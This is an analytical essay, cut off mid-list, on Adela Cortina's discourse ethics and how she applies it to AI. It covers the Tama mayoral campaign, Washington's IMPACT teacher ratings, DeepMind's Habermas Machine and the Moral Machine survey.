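# Adela Cortina's case for discourse ethics as the basis of AI ethics

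## Discourse ethics and Cortina's ethics of cordial reason

Discourse ethics holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a free and equal exchange of reasons. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed the theory in the 1970s from Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant had asked each person to test a rule alone, by considering whether she could will it as a law for everybody. Apel and Habermas proposed that those affected test it together in discussion. Those affected include everyone whose interests the norm touches, even if nobody consulted them.

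Adela Cortina, emeritus professor of ethics and political philosophy at the University of Valencia, has defended and revised this theory since the 1980s. In 2008 she became the first woman to enter Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences as a full member. She turned to artificial intelligence (AI) late in her career, mostly in speeches: the academy address *Ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2019); a lecture on democratic education, printed in Martínez and Cortina (2022), *Solemne investidura com a doctora honoris causa de la professora Adela Cortina*; the book *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2024); and the academy addresses *¿Pueden ser personas los sistemas inteligentes?* (2025) and *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?* (2026). In all of them she applies a moral theory whose main lines she had settled by 2007.

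### Four claims and three uses of reason

Take a tenant who knocks at her upstairs neighbour's door. She tells him that his drumming comes through her ceiling until one in the morning, that she is desperate for sleep, and that he ought to stop at eleven. On Habermas's analysis she has made four claims in one breath:

- **Intelligibility:** he can understand what she is telling him.
- **Truth:** the drumming does come through the ceiling until one.
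- **Truthfulness:** she means what she says, and the noise is not a pretext for some other quarrel.
- **Rightness:** she has a right to ask, because neighbours owe each other some quiet at night.

The neighbour can contest any of these claims. He may answer that he was away all week, or that nobody in the building has ever kept quiet hours, and then she owes him reasons. Conill Sancho (2023), in *Ética discursiva e inteligencia artificial*, gives a list that also includes sense and authenticity. He treats such claims as conditions of human speech in general, because without them people could not coordinate their actions by reaching an understanding.

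The tenant could instead have bought earplugs. That would be instrumental reason, the use of reason to find effective means to ends that one does not question. She could also have told the neighbour, falsely, that the landlord was looking for an excuse to evict him. That would be strategic reason, a form of instrumental reason in which one influences people for one's own ends instead of convincing them. By putting her case and staying to hear his, she uses communicative reason, which aims at understanding through claims that the other person can accept or challenge. All three approaches might give her the same quiet night, but the neighbour stops for reasons he was free to reject only in the last case.

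According to Conill Sancho, Cortina holds that the communicative use of language takes precedence over the strategic one because mutual understanding is the aim built into language. The Frankfurt School, the group of German social critics from which Habermas came, had complained that instrumental reason is useful for choosing means but not for recognizing common ends. Cortina thinks communicative reason is eclipsed in the present century too.

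### The two principles

Once the neighbour disputes whether the request is right, the conversation shifts from the drums to a rule. Habermas calls this kind of conversation a practical discourse, and his discourse principle, (D), makes it the test of a norm's validity. In Cortina's formulation, which Rodríguez Medina (2014) adopts in *Ética de la razón cordial como complemento y fundamento de una ética*, a norm can claim validity only if all those affected accept it, or could accept it, as participants in a practical discourse.

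(D) gives participants no guidance on which arguments should count. Habermas provides this guidance with the universalisation principle (U), under which a norm is valid only if all those affected can freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would foreseeably have for the interests of each. Conill Sancho describes this as Kant's categorical imperative with the consequences for people's interests added.

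Suppose the tenants now meet and agree unanimously to allow drumming all day and forbid it after eleven. A nurse on the third floor, who works nights and sleeps by day, missed the meeting because she was on shift. The vote does not make the rule valid. If she could not accept its effect on her sleep, the rule fails (U), even if everyone at the meeting was happy with it. In *Ética del discurso*, Cortina (2013) writes that those affected should talk in conditions as close to symmetry as possible, and that a norm is just when they are ready to accept it because it satisfies universalisable interests, meaning interests they could all endorse.

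### Apel's argument for the procedure

Apel argues that anyone who asks why they should accept this test has already accepted it.

1. A sceptic denies that she owes other people any moral consideration, and she offers reasons for the denial.
2. By offering reasons she claims that her view would survive objections. If it survives only because certain people keep quiet, she has not justified it.
3. She therefore relies on every being capable of speech as a possible source of objections, and on the better argument alone to settle the matter. In this sense she already treats all of them as equal partners.
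4. If she then asserts that some of them have no standing to object, the content of her assertion conflicts with what she must assume in order to make it. Apel calls this a performative contradiction. A person who says aloud "I am not speaking" commits a simpler one.
5. Nobody can argue against these assumptions without making them, so Apel concludes that they need no further proof.

The resulting basic norm, which Cortina (2007) quotes from Apel in *Ethica cordis*, is that we must recognise all beings capable of linguistic communication as persons, because each is at least a potential partner in discussion and the justification of thought cannot exclude any of them. Cortina calls someone recognised in this way a valid interlocutor, a person entitled to give and demand reasons about matters that affect her. Such a person has an equal right to join the discussion and to have her interests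 weighed. She also has a duty to let only the best argument persuade her.

Apel and Habermas disagree about how much this proves. Apel thinks reflection on the conditions of arguing yields an ultimate foundation. Habermas presents his version as a reconstruction of what competent speakers already know how to do, open to correction like other hypotheses. Cortina notes this difference in method but builds on what the two share, though she leans toward Apel's approach.

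### Why the procedure is not enough for Cortina

Cortina's first objection is that discourse ethics falls back into the solitary moral reasoning it was meant to replace. People in a real dialogue can agree to something monstrous. A defender of discourse ethics will answer that an ideal dialogue would have rejected it, but each participant has to work out alone what an ideal dialogue would have decided. Cortina argues that the participant must therefore either accept whatever the group agrees on or return to a private test much like Kant's.

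Cortina responds by spelling out what any agreement presupposes. Participants must grant each other what she calls pragmatic rights, such as the right to take part and to have their interests considered. Those rights are empty unless people also have moral rights to life, to free expression and to the material and cultural means of taking part on roughly equal terms. An agreement that strips someone of these rights is unjust because it undermines the procedure that produced it. Anyone who argues in earnest must therefore also help those affected, outside the discussion itself, to become able to defend their own interests. The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson objected that this values autonomy only as a condition for taking part in debate. Cortina replies that autonomy is valuable both for that purpose and in itself.

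Her other complaint is about motive. A person may follow every step of Apel's argument and not care. Sánchez Pachón (2015), in *Adela Cortina*, quotes her on the "abyss" between what people declare about moral principles and what they do. A purely procedural ethics barely addresses this problem, so she makes her main additions here. She calls the result the ethics of cordial reason, or *ethica cordis*, from the Latin for heart, and it adds feeling, esteem and compassion to argument as conditions of moral recognition.

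Cortina describes two ways to think of ties between people. If we create them by contract, we will make them with those who can be useful to us, and some people will never be useful to anyone. If the ties already exist, leaving someone out means refusing a claim that was there before we chose anything. She plays on the Latin root, in which a *ligatio*, a bond, gives rise to an *ob-ligatio*, an obligation. Sánchez Pachón recounts that Cortina illustrates the point with H. G. Wells's novel *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, in which a scientist tries to turn animals into human beings in a hurry, partly by drilling them in the law. They end up killing him and returning to the wild. Cortina thinks the attempt lacked mutual recognition, without which a law is only something to recite.

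Habermas and Apel separate norms from values, arguing that norms can be universal while values depend on who holds them. In her reception speech at the academy, *Lo justo como núcleo de las ciencias morales y políticas*, Cortina Orts (2008) answers that someone who cannot esteem justice as a value has no reason to care whether a norm is just. The rules of discourse contain many values, such as equality and autonomy, which attract people to the procedure before any argument begins.

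Cortina defines **compassion** as the capacity to share the suffering, and also the joy, of people whom one recognises as one's own flesh, rather than as the condescension of the strong. She also borrows the philosopher Nancy Sherman's remark that without compassion we may miss the suffering of others, and without indignation we may fail to perceive injustice. In the drumming case, for example, someone has to notice that the nurse is missing.

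Cortina also requires participants to have a trained character. They bring interests and prejudices they may not be aware of, so they need what she calls virtues of dialogue: openness to correction, readiness to recognise the rights of others, commitment to justice, and hope that agreement is possible.

### The principles of a cordial civic ethics

Cortina wanted more than a theory of foundations. Her starting point was Spain after the Franco dictatorship, when one official moral code gave way to many ways of living and it was unclear what citizens still had in common. Her proposal in *Ética mínima* (1986) was a civic ethics of minimums: requirements of justice that everyone can demand of everyone else. Religious and secular ideals of happiness, which she calls maximums, remain a matter of invitation. The cordial version keeps this scheme. Rodríguez Medina sets out five principles from her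 2007 book, *Ética de la razón cordial*:

1. **Non-instrumentalisation.** Do not use people merely as means, whether in private life or through institutions.
2. **Capabilities.** Empower people to pursue their own life plans and to take part as valid interlocutors.
3. **Distributive justice.** Share burdens and benefits fairly, with universalisable interests as the reference point.
4. **Dialogue.** Let those affected by norms take part in the dialogue about them.
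5. **Responsibility for defenceless non-human beings.** Limit harm to animals and support sustainable development.

Cortina's own articles argue for most of this directly. In *Ethica cordis* she defends dialogue and the empowerment of those affected at length, and in *Ética del discurso* she defines morality by the demand that we always treat one another also as ends. The principle about non-human beings needs more care, because discourse ethics has no obvious place for creatures that cannot talk. In her 2008 speech, Cortina reserves the word "person" for beings with communicative competence, "actual or virtual", a phrase meant to cover infants and people with severe mental disabilities, and she expressly withholds it from animals. This conflicts with Rodríguez Medina's remark that she extends the concept of a person to beings other than humans. She does hold that we have a duty to animals,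 but she bases it on appreciation of something valuable and vulnerable, not on reciprocal recognition.

### Do the rules of argument bind people when they act?

Habermas himself pressed the best-known objection to Apel's argument. Even if every step is sound, the argument establishes only rules that people cannot avoid while they are arguing, and these need not bind them once they stop. A landlord could listen fairly to every tenant at a meeting and then turn off their heating without contradicting anything he had to assume in order to argue. Albrecht Wellmer, another philosopher of the Frankfurt tradition, clarified the problem in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986) by distinguishing the rational obligation to consider arguments, whoever makes them, from the moral obligation to consider people, even when their arguments are poor. Step 3 of Apel's argument moves from the first obligation to the second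 rather quickly.

Habermas's remedy was to use the presuppositions only to support (U), a rule for arguing, and to leave it to actual discourses to produce norms for action. Conill Sancho quotes Apel's admission that it always takes a commitment nobody can prove to put reason into practice through a good will.

Cortina does not take up the objection by name in *Ethica cordis*, but her revisions bear on it. She begins the bond between people with communicative action, through which they coordinate their plans and without which there is no human life, rather than with argument. The landlord already recognised his tenants as people who can answer back when he signed their leases and asked them to let the plumber in, so he cannot stop recognising them when the meeting closes. Her list of presupposed rights also extends beyond the meeting, since a family without heating would struggle to attend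 and argue at the next one.

This narrows the gap a good deal, though I doubt it delivers proof. One case to consider, which is not Cortina's, is a fraudster.

He treats his victims as competent speakers every day because his trade depends on it. Cortina can answer that he relies on a trust that honest speakers maintain, and that his use of language is the inferior one. He can agree with both points. They imply that not everyone could live as he does, but they don't establish that he has a reason to stop.

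He lacks any concern for the people he cheats. Cortina would agree, which is why she brings in esteem and compassion. Her case therefore no longer rests on contradiction alone, as Apel's refutation of the sceptic was meant to. In the 2008 speech, Cortina Orts describes people who cannot appreciate values as morally illiterate, which implies that they need teaching rather than refutation. Her bond explains well why someone with ordinary sympathies still has obligations after the discussion ends. It also gives everyone else grounds to blame a person without those sympathies, but it gives that person no argument he must accept.

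### Does feeling weaken the claim to universality?

Discourse ethics left feeling out because sympathy favours people near us over people far away, and because people differ in what moves them. Reviewing Cortina's book, Molina Velásquez (2008) argued that the trouble with following one's heart is that no two hearts are identical. Cortina is aware of the problem. She discusses neuroscientists who find evolved codes in the human brain for helping one's own group and repelling strangers, and she refuses to call these codes moral because they are not universal. She also raises an objection to her own view, familiar from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, that some people are blind to certain values.

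Cortina Orts replies that values are relational but not relative: they exist for beings able to appreciate them, but those beings do not invent them. She also holds that feelings carry information and can be trained, as Aristotle saw in the *Rhetoric*, so a narrow sympathy can be widened. Feeling does not change the test of a norm. In *Ethica cordis* the best argument is still the one that satisfies universalisable interests, and feeling prepares people to recognise it. She adds that the well placed benefit from privilege, so what can be universalised will tend to favour the badly placed, and wanting that result takes some compassion.

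Universality survives under this division of labour. Compassion makes the tenants notice the nurse and care about her sleep, but whether the rule is just is still settled by argument, in which she has a voice. A problem arises only if feeling is also supposed to settle that question. Cortina sometimes writes as if it could, as when she ends *Ethica cordis* by saying that we know justice through the heart as well as through argument.

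Her own criticism of a rival method counts against that stronger reading. In the 2008 speech she rejects reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and considered intuitions until they fit together. Her evidence is that the philosophers Peter Carruthers, Tom Regan and Martha Nussbaum all applied it to the treatment of animals and reached different conclusions, because each began from a different reading of what society believes. The same complaint applies to educated compassion, although Cortina does not say so. All three philosophers have trained sensibilities, and an appeal to the heart would not resolve their disagreement.

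## Algorithms that decide for people: a mayoral election in Tokyo and teacher dismissals in Washington

### Who stood for mayor of Tama

*Ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Cortina, 2019) opens with the April 2018 mayoral election in Tama New Town, in western Tokyo. Cortina recounts that an android with feminine features named Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor and came third in the second round with 4,013 votes. The campaign promised to end corruption and offer everyone fair and balanced opportunities. It also promised that an algorithm would replace the emotional weaknesses of human politicians with an objective analysis of data on citizens' opinions, preferences and habits.

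Michihito Matsuda, a man who ran for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts, put a picture of a robot on his posters. SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts wants AI to* (2018) describes the 44-year-old urging residents, in a speech outside Tama Center Station, to let AI determine policy from city data. According to grape Japan's *An AI Candidate Is Running For Mayor In Tokyo, Promising Impartial Politics*, Matsuda himself was the candidate, used a robot avatar in his publicity, and meant to rely heavily on AI if he won. Outlets such as RT spread the story that a robot had run, and RT's *Robot's mayoral race* credited "a robot" with about 4,000 votes. Japanese law does not allow a robot to run for office. When the party Path to Rebirth named a chatbot penguin as its leader in 2025, the American broadcaster KEYT reported that election candidates must be Japanese citizens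 and that a party's legal representative must be a natural person.

Cortina also mistakenly refers to a "second round." Tama voted only once, on 15 April, and the incumbent, Hiroyuki Abe, won comfortably. The exact figure of 4,013 votes for Matsuda comes from her account, though it fits RT's round number. Tama City's turnout sheet, *多摩市長選挙 投票状況* (2022), lists 44,788 voters in the 2018 election, which would give him about 9%. He had won 3,509 votes in 2014, and a gain of some 500 in four years is weak evidence for Cortina's claim that his proposal met with high acceptance.

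### Using a system and handing it the decision

Cortina names two backers of the robot candidate: Tetsuzo Matsumoto, a vice-president of the telecoms company SoftBank, and Norio Murakami, formerly of Google Japan. By her account, Matsumoto believes that human self-interest is leading the species towards extinction, and that an AI without emotions could foresee the consequences of policies and govern for the common good. She found similar hopes at an investment fund that had put an algorithm called Vital on its board in 2014, and in New Zealand, where a "virtual politician" called SAM was campaigning for the 2020 elections.

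She answers that using an intelligent system to help make decisions is entirely different from delegating to it decisions that matter in people's lives. Matsumoto would be using the system if he stood for office and consulted it, but delegating to it if he let it govern. She misidentifies the candidate, but the distinction does not depend on that. Machines can have functional autonomy, the ability to act without an operator. On her view they cannot decide what ought to be done or which goals are worth pursuing, so they cannot be responsible for the result. She concludes that a human being must always make the final decision and be ready to give reasons for it.

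The true story of Tama is a harder test of this rule than the one Cortina tells. A robot mayor would be an obvious case of delegation, but Matsuda would have held the office and signed the orders himself, after promising to rely on the system's recommendations. Some Japanese commenters called the campaign a stunt because a human would be in charge anyway. Cortina does not discuss such a case, but the second half of her rule settles it. Suppose a resident asks why her bus route has closed, and the mayor can answer only that the system recommended it. Legally, he made the final decision, but he has no reasons to give for it, so under her rule he has delegated it.

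European law has faced the same difficulty. Cortina cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific legislation. A lender could once have argued that its staff, not the credit agency's software, rejected an applicant. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

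Matsumoto could still ask what is wrong with delegation if the system serves people's interests better than they do. The nurse who missed the tenants' meeting supports his case, since a system with data on everyone's sleeping hours might have flagged her situation before her neighbours noticed it. But the universalisation principle (U) requires that she could accept the rule's effects on her, and a preference inferred from data is not acceptance. She might tolerate daytime drumming in return for a quieter flat at the back, or think the whole building is wrong about what neighbours owe each other. To find out, someone has to ask her and give her the chance to reply.

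### The eclipse of communicative reason

Cortina sees the Tama campaign as an example of a wider disorder, which she describes using concepts from Habermas. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), Habermas argued that people seek knowledge out of three basic interests. The technical interest, which guides the natural sciences, is in predicting and controlling things. The practical interest is in understanding one another well enough to live together. The emancipatory interest is in escaping constraints that look natural but serve somebody's power.

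A decision about the bus route could involve all three kinds of knowledge. The town would use technical knowledge to predict how many passengers it will lose if the bus runs once an hour. Whether a town with an ageing population owes its older residents a bus that loses money is a practical question, and better forecasts will not answer it. Emancipatory knowledge would be involved if someone discovered that the figures used to show the route was hopeless came from a company that wanted to drop it.

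In *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*, Cortina (2022) adopts Habermas and Apel's demand that people decide through dialogue how to use science and technology. She worries that the technical interest in control, in the hands of economic and political powers, will determine this instead. In *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, Cortina (2024) goes further and argues that strategic reason, which influences people without trying to convince them, has come to fill the whole public space. In the book's subtitle, she calls this the eclipse of communicative reason.

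The phrase recalls *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), in which Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School, set out the school's criticism of instrumental reason. Horkheimer had trouble saying what could resist it, because he thought reason itself was deeply damaged. Habermas argued that the claims people make in ordinary speech could resist it. Cortina relies on Habermas's answer in her version of the eclipse, where communicative reason is obscured and people could bring it back by taking more care over how they speak to each other.

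The book's opening chapter does not give enough support for the diagnosis as a historical claim. Cortina points to the emotive lies that shape public opinion and observes that liars rarely face consequences, treating the broadcaster Fox's settlement of nearly $800 million with the voting-machine company Dominion as a rare exception. Fox did not need AI to air false claims about the 2020 election, and Cortina presents AI mainly as multiplying the channels through which people can mislead each other. She does not compare the present with an earlier period when communicative reason was stronger. The diagnosis is more persuasive as a description of a recurrent mistake. People treat a question about what they should want as one they can settle with data, as Matsuda's campaign did openly.

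### Superintelligence and the duty not to deceive

In his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", Habermas argued that science and technology had begun to legitimise domination. Governments could present political choices as technical necessities, and citizens who accepted this had nothing left to debate. Cortina extends the argument to promises about technology. Her examples are the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that the "singularity", when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, will arrive in 2045, and José Luis Cordeiro and David Wood's prediction that the same year will bring "the death of death".

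Her first criticism of such claims, taken from Kant, is that science covers only what experience could confirm or refute. Someone who starts from real advances in medicine or computing and ends at immortality has left science while still relying on its prestige. She considers it legitimate to sketch a utopia as something to aim for, but thinks a "scientific utopia" is a deception.

Then she asks who gains from promises that cannot be kept. She follows Marx and the Frankfurt School, who saw ideology as a distorted picture of reality that serves the powerful. These promises appeal to deep human wishes, such as the wish not to die, and may bring money, prestige and power to the people who make them. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, invite the public to discuss their plans, but she argues that if the public's information is false,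 the discussion only gives the plans a legitimacy they have not earned.

This is why not deceiving is the first duty of technoscience, as a section heading in the 2024 book puts it. The other duties depend on dialogue among those affected, and people who have been misled about a technology's consequences cannot accept those consequences in the sense that (U) requires. If a city diverts its health budget to longevity research because its residents believe death will be curable by 2045, they have not really consented to the shorter lives they will have when its clinics lose funding.

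The duty is sound, but Cortina's use of it against superintelligence has weaknesses. People can check a forecast for 2045 when that year comes, unlike the questions Kant thought unanswerable, such as whether the world had a beginning. And a promise that attracts investors may still be true. In 2022 she also classed artificial general intelligence as unscientific and described existing systems as specialists in narrow tasks. General-purpose models now write software and prove open mathematical conjectures, so that part of her argument is out of date.

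The part of Cortina's argument that still holds is the demand that people who make forecasts state their evidence and uncertainty and disclose what they stand to gain. Her article applies this only to the promoters of superintelligence, but it applies equally to a company that assures the public, without good evidence, that its systems will never get out of control.

### How IMPACT rated Sarah Wysocki

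Authorities can shut people out of a discussion by deceiving them, but also by giving them a score without explaining it. Cortina's example comes from *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In 2007 Adrian Fenty, the mayor of Washington, D.C., set out to improve the city's failing schools, and his schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, blamed poor teaching. In 2009 she introduced a teacher rating system called IMPACT and dismissed teachers who scored too low. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, lost her job this way in 2011, although her principal, her pupils and their parents valued her highly.

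For teachers of reading and mathematics in the tested grades, half of the IMPACT score was a "value-added" estimate. The consultancy Mathematica built a statistical model that predicted each pupil's end-of-year test result from earlier results and background characteristics. If a class did worse than predicted, the model attributed the shortfall to the teacher. Classroom observations made up 35% of the score, and the rest came from the teacher's contribution to the school and the school's overall results. Cortina describes the purpose as avoiding human bias, such as friendship with the principal, but a good part of the score still came from human observers. Wysocki's observers rated her well, but her value-added estimate lowered her total score.

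Wysocki asked how the model had arrived at her score. According to Cortina, she got no answer from Mathematica, whose programmers and statisticians deferred to the machines. O'Neil reports that Wysocki suspected her pupils' results from the previous year had been inflated, since they had arrived with good scores, yet some struggled to read simple sentences. If teachers at their previous schools had corrected the answer sheets to protect their own ratings, the model would have set the pupils' expected scores far too high, and Wysocki would have been blamed for a decline that never happened.

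Cortina writes that a private school then hired her. O'Neil writes that the new job was in an affluent school district in northern Virginia, so it seems that poorer children in Washington lost a good teacher to better-off children nearby.

### From valid interlocutor to a right to explanation

Many guidelines list explicability among the principles of AI ethics. Cortina derives it from people's status as valid interlocutors, since nobody can contest a decision without knowing what it is based on. Those affected by an algorithm must therefore be able to find out who built it, with what aims and what biases. She admits that this is very demanding, because in a digital world algorithms often affect all of humanity.

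Wysocki lacked the information to challenge two of the four kinds of claim from the quarrel over drumming. By dismissing her on the basis of the score, the school district claimed that her pupils had learned less than they should have (truth) and that it was therefore entitled to let her go (rightness). To challenge the first claim, she needed the predictions for her own class and the earlier test results behind them. The model's source code would have been of little use. To challenge the second, she needed to know why test results counted for half and who had decided that.

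Teachers had little say on that last point even as a group, because the law in Washington kept the evaluation system out of collective bargaining. A full explanation of her score would not have changed this. Cortina's premise supports a right to take part in setting the rule as well as a right to have it explained, and a school district could explain the rule while still refusing teachers any part in setting it.

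In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much explanation a person must be given for an automated decision. A phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula was not enough and that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, which is close to what Wysocki needed.

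### Did the system work?

Cortina adds that human supervision is also necessary for efficiency, which she considers obvious from Wysocki's case. One case is not enough to establish that claim. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff (2015) studied IMPACT as a whole and found that it had changed teaching in the way its designers wanted.

A study of IMPACT, Washington's teacher evaluation system, compared teachers just above and just below its cut-off scores. Scores ran from 100 to 400, and a teacher below 250 but not in the lowest band was rated "minimally effective". A second such rating in a row meant dismissal. Teachers who scored 249 and 251 are probably much alike, so a sharp difference in what they do next is likely to come from the threat of dismissal. Teachers just below 250 were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, an increase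 of more than half. Those who stayed improved their scores by 0.27 of a standard deviation, a moderate gain. Near the top cut-off, where a repeat of the highest rating brought a permanent pay rise, scores improved by 0.24 of a standard deviation. The dismissal threat had an effect only after the second year's ratings, when teachers had seen that the district would carry it out.

The study measured performance by IMPACT's own scores, so it did not show whether the pupils benefited. Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017) then examined test results in *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*. When low-rated teachers left, achievement in the grades they had taught rose by 0.21 of a standard deviation in mathematics and 0.14 in reading.

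This is good evidence that IMPACT was effective on average, and Cortina's one case does not outweigh it. It is much weaker evidence that the district could do without human supervision. Fewer than a fifth of the teachers had value-added scores at all. For most of the others, the largest component of the rating was the judgement of trained observers, so the two studies mainly show the effect strong incentives can have when attached to a largely human rating. Neither study compared IMPACT with a version in which someone reviewed doubtful scores before a dismissal. Such a reviewer would have had errors to catch, since *The Washington Post* reported in December 2013 that faulty value-added calculations had affected the ratings of 44 teachers, one of whom the district had dismissed.

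Cortina's case for explanation does not depend on the efficiency claim, because evidence that a system is effective does not establish that it is legitimate, or the reverse. Even if IMPACT had raised results every year and rarely made errors, Wysocki would still have lost her job for reasons that nobody could give her. A district could also explain a useless rating to everyone's satisfaction.

They are connected, though, and Cortina says little about how. Pupils are among those affected by a rule on dismissing teachers, so (U) requires their interests to count. If pupils do learn more mathematics under the rule, a teacher who opposes it has to answer that point. The studies belong in the discussion as evidence about consequences, but they cannot replace it, because they do not establish how many mistaken dismissals the gain is worth, or whether teachers could accept the risk if they had a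 fair appeal.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also be used in a discussion without deciding anything. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system they named the Habermas Machine. It works with small groups, usually about five people, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

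1. Each participant writes down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one.
4. The participants read the winning draft and write criticisms of it.
5. The system produces revised statements, and the participants choose between them.

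The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and they rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were other participants, paid a bonus for writing well-liked statements, so the result does not show that the system outperforms a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the process. The revised statements also gave minority criticisms more weight than would be proportional to the minority's size. The main findings were replicated in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to resemble the British population.

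By Cortina's distinction, this is use and not delegation, because the participants supply the opinions, criticise the draft and choose the result, and no policy follows automatically. Matsuda, by contrast, promised to let AI determine policy from city data.

It is less clear whether this is dialogue. The participants respond to drafts and never address one another. If one of them thinks that sixteen-year-olds are too easily led, another cannot ask her how she knows, or whether she would say the same of eighty-year-olds. The system also selects drafts by predicting which ones people will like. A statement can score well because it meets everyone's objections or because it is vague enough to avoid them, and a prediction of approval does not distinguish the two. The difference matters a great deal in discourse ethics, because people have been convinced only in the first case. The system does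 not check facts either, so a group can agree on a falsehood.

These are reasons to use the machine for less than its name suggests. A group could start a conversation from its draft, which would help with a tedious task but still leave the members to argue. If they instead treated the final statement as their considered agreement, they would have skipped justifying themselves to each other. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and several co-authors defend the approach as a way to ease an old trade-off, since large numbers of people find it hard to deliberate in depth and on equal terms. This is a serious argument, because a town the size of Tama cannot hold one conversation.

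Some politicians already use AI to listen at that scale. The Japanese party Team Mirai invites citizens to discuss a policy with an AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics by early December 2025, with nearly a third of the interview time spent on a bill to shrink the national parliament. The party publishes the sessions anonymously, so anyone can check its account of public opinion against what people said, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants saw only the group statement.

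Both methods depend on people being willing to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) had a representative sample of 1,850 Germans read about deliberation run either by AI or by humans. Those who read about the AI version were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion, and people who already saw AI as a risk were the most reluctant. If reluctant people stay away, the remaining participants may agree more easily, but they cannot accept anything on behalf of those who are absent.

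## Who should set the norms for AI: surveys, expert principles and dialogue

### Forty million answers about a car crash

In 2016 a team led by Iyad Rahwan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine, which asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill. Edmond Awad, Rahwan and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), published in *Nature*. Each visitor judged thirteen accidents in which the brakes had failed and the car could either stay on course or swerve, killing one group or the other. The site randomly varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected visitors' choices.

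People in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With everything else averaged out, a young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. Respondents also spared executives more often than homeless people.

The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, along with France and some territories once under French rule. Respondents there had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and a stronger one for women and the physically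 fit. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality favoured executives over homeless people more strongly.

### What a majority's preference leaves open

Cortina discusses the experiment in her 2024 book. She writes that the *Nature* article gave rise to the platform, when the platform came first, but her objection does not depend on that. She argues that knowing what most respondents prefer helps us understand the world we live in, but does not establish what is most valuable or what we ought to do.

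The respondents were volunteers, mostly young men with a college education, but a better sample would not fix the problem. The result about homeless people illustrates this, though Cortina, who is well known in Spain for coining the word "aporophobia" (the rejection of the poor), does not use this example. A perfectly representative sample might still prefer to run over the homeless man. Under the universalisation principle (U), he would have to be able to accept that rule himself, and nobody asked him whether he could. The link with inequality also suggests that some answers reflect an injustice the norm ought to correct. Nor could anybody ask respondents for their reasons. Conill Sancho similarly distinguishes public opinion from public reason.

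Patrici Calvo, a philosopher of the same school, is harsher. In *Hiperética artificial* (2024), he treats the Moral Machine as a case of "etification", which means converting people's moral opinions and habits into data from which an algorithm works out by majority what is just. He thinks such projects rest on the false belief that a machine can establish what is right by counting.

That criticism is unfair to the *Nature* article. Awad and his co-authors wrote that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy, but that policymakers should know what they are, because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. They also compared their results with the rules of a German ethics commission, which in 2017 had forbidden choosing victims by personal features such as age, a rule most respondents would have broken. On Cortina's view, the commission should explain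 its rule but has no reason yet to change it.

Cortina argues against letting each region program its machines according to its own values, which is another conclusion that could be drawn from the clusters. She uses an argument that Apel made more than half a century ago: science and technology now have effects across the whole planet, so people need common norms for dealing with them. These norms concern justice and leave each person free to choose a way of life. For example, families in Seville and Osaka may reasonably disagree about whether an ageing mother should live with her children. But whether a company should be allowed to sell recordings from her bedroom is a matter for common norms, because it concerns justice and the company may well be in neither country.

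Apel's argument shows that norms are needed, but not that people from all three clusters could agree on them. Cortina therefore has to offer a method for reaching that agreement.

### A framework for everyone and rules for each field

Cortina's method has two levels. A general framework protects persons everywhere. Within it, people work out specific norms for each field, such as elderly care, finance or warfare, drawing on the experience of those affected and of experts.

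Cortina wants the framework to rest on duties because a duty protects each person as valuable in their own right. She objects that utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest good of the greatest number, adds up welfare and so always leaves somebody out. It appeals to engineers because it turns ethics into calculation. Duties also cause problems when someone writes them into a machine as fixed rules. If a military robot must never kill children, for example, the enemy can put child soldiers in the front line. She therefore denies that anyone can deduce specific norms from the framework, and holds that people learn what a principle means partly by applying it.

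Her main example of a machine with an ethical principle is Nao, a small robot that reminds residents of a care home to take their medicine. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed it in 2010 in roughly this way:

1. They chose three duties from medical ethics: to benefit the patient, to prevent harm to her, and to respect her autonomy. Each duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it.
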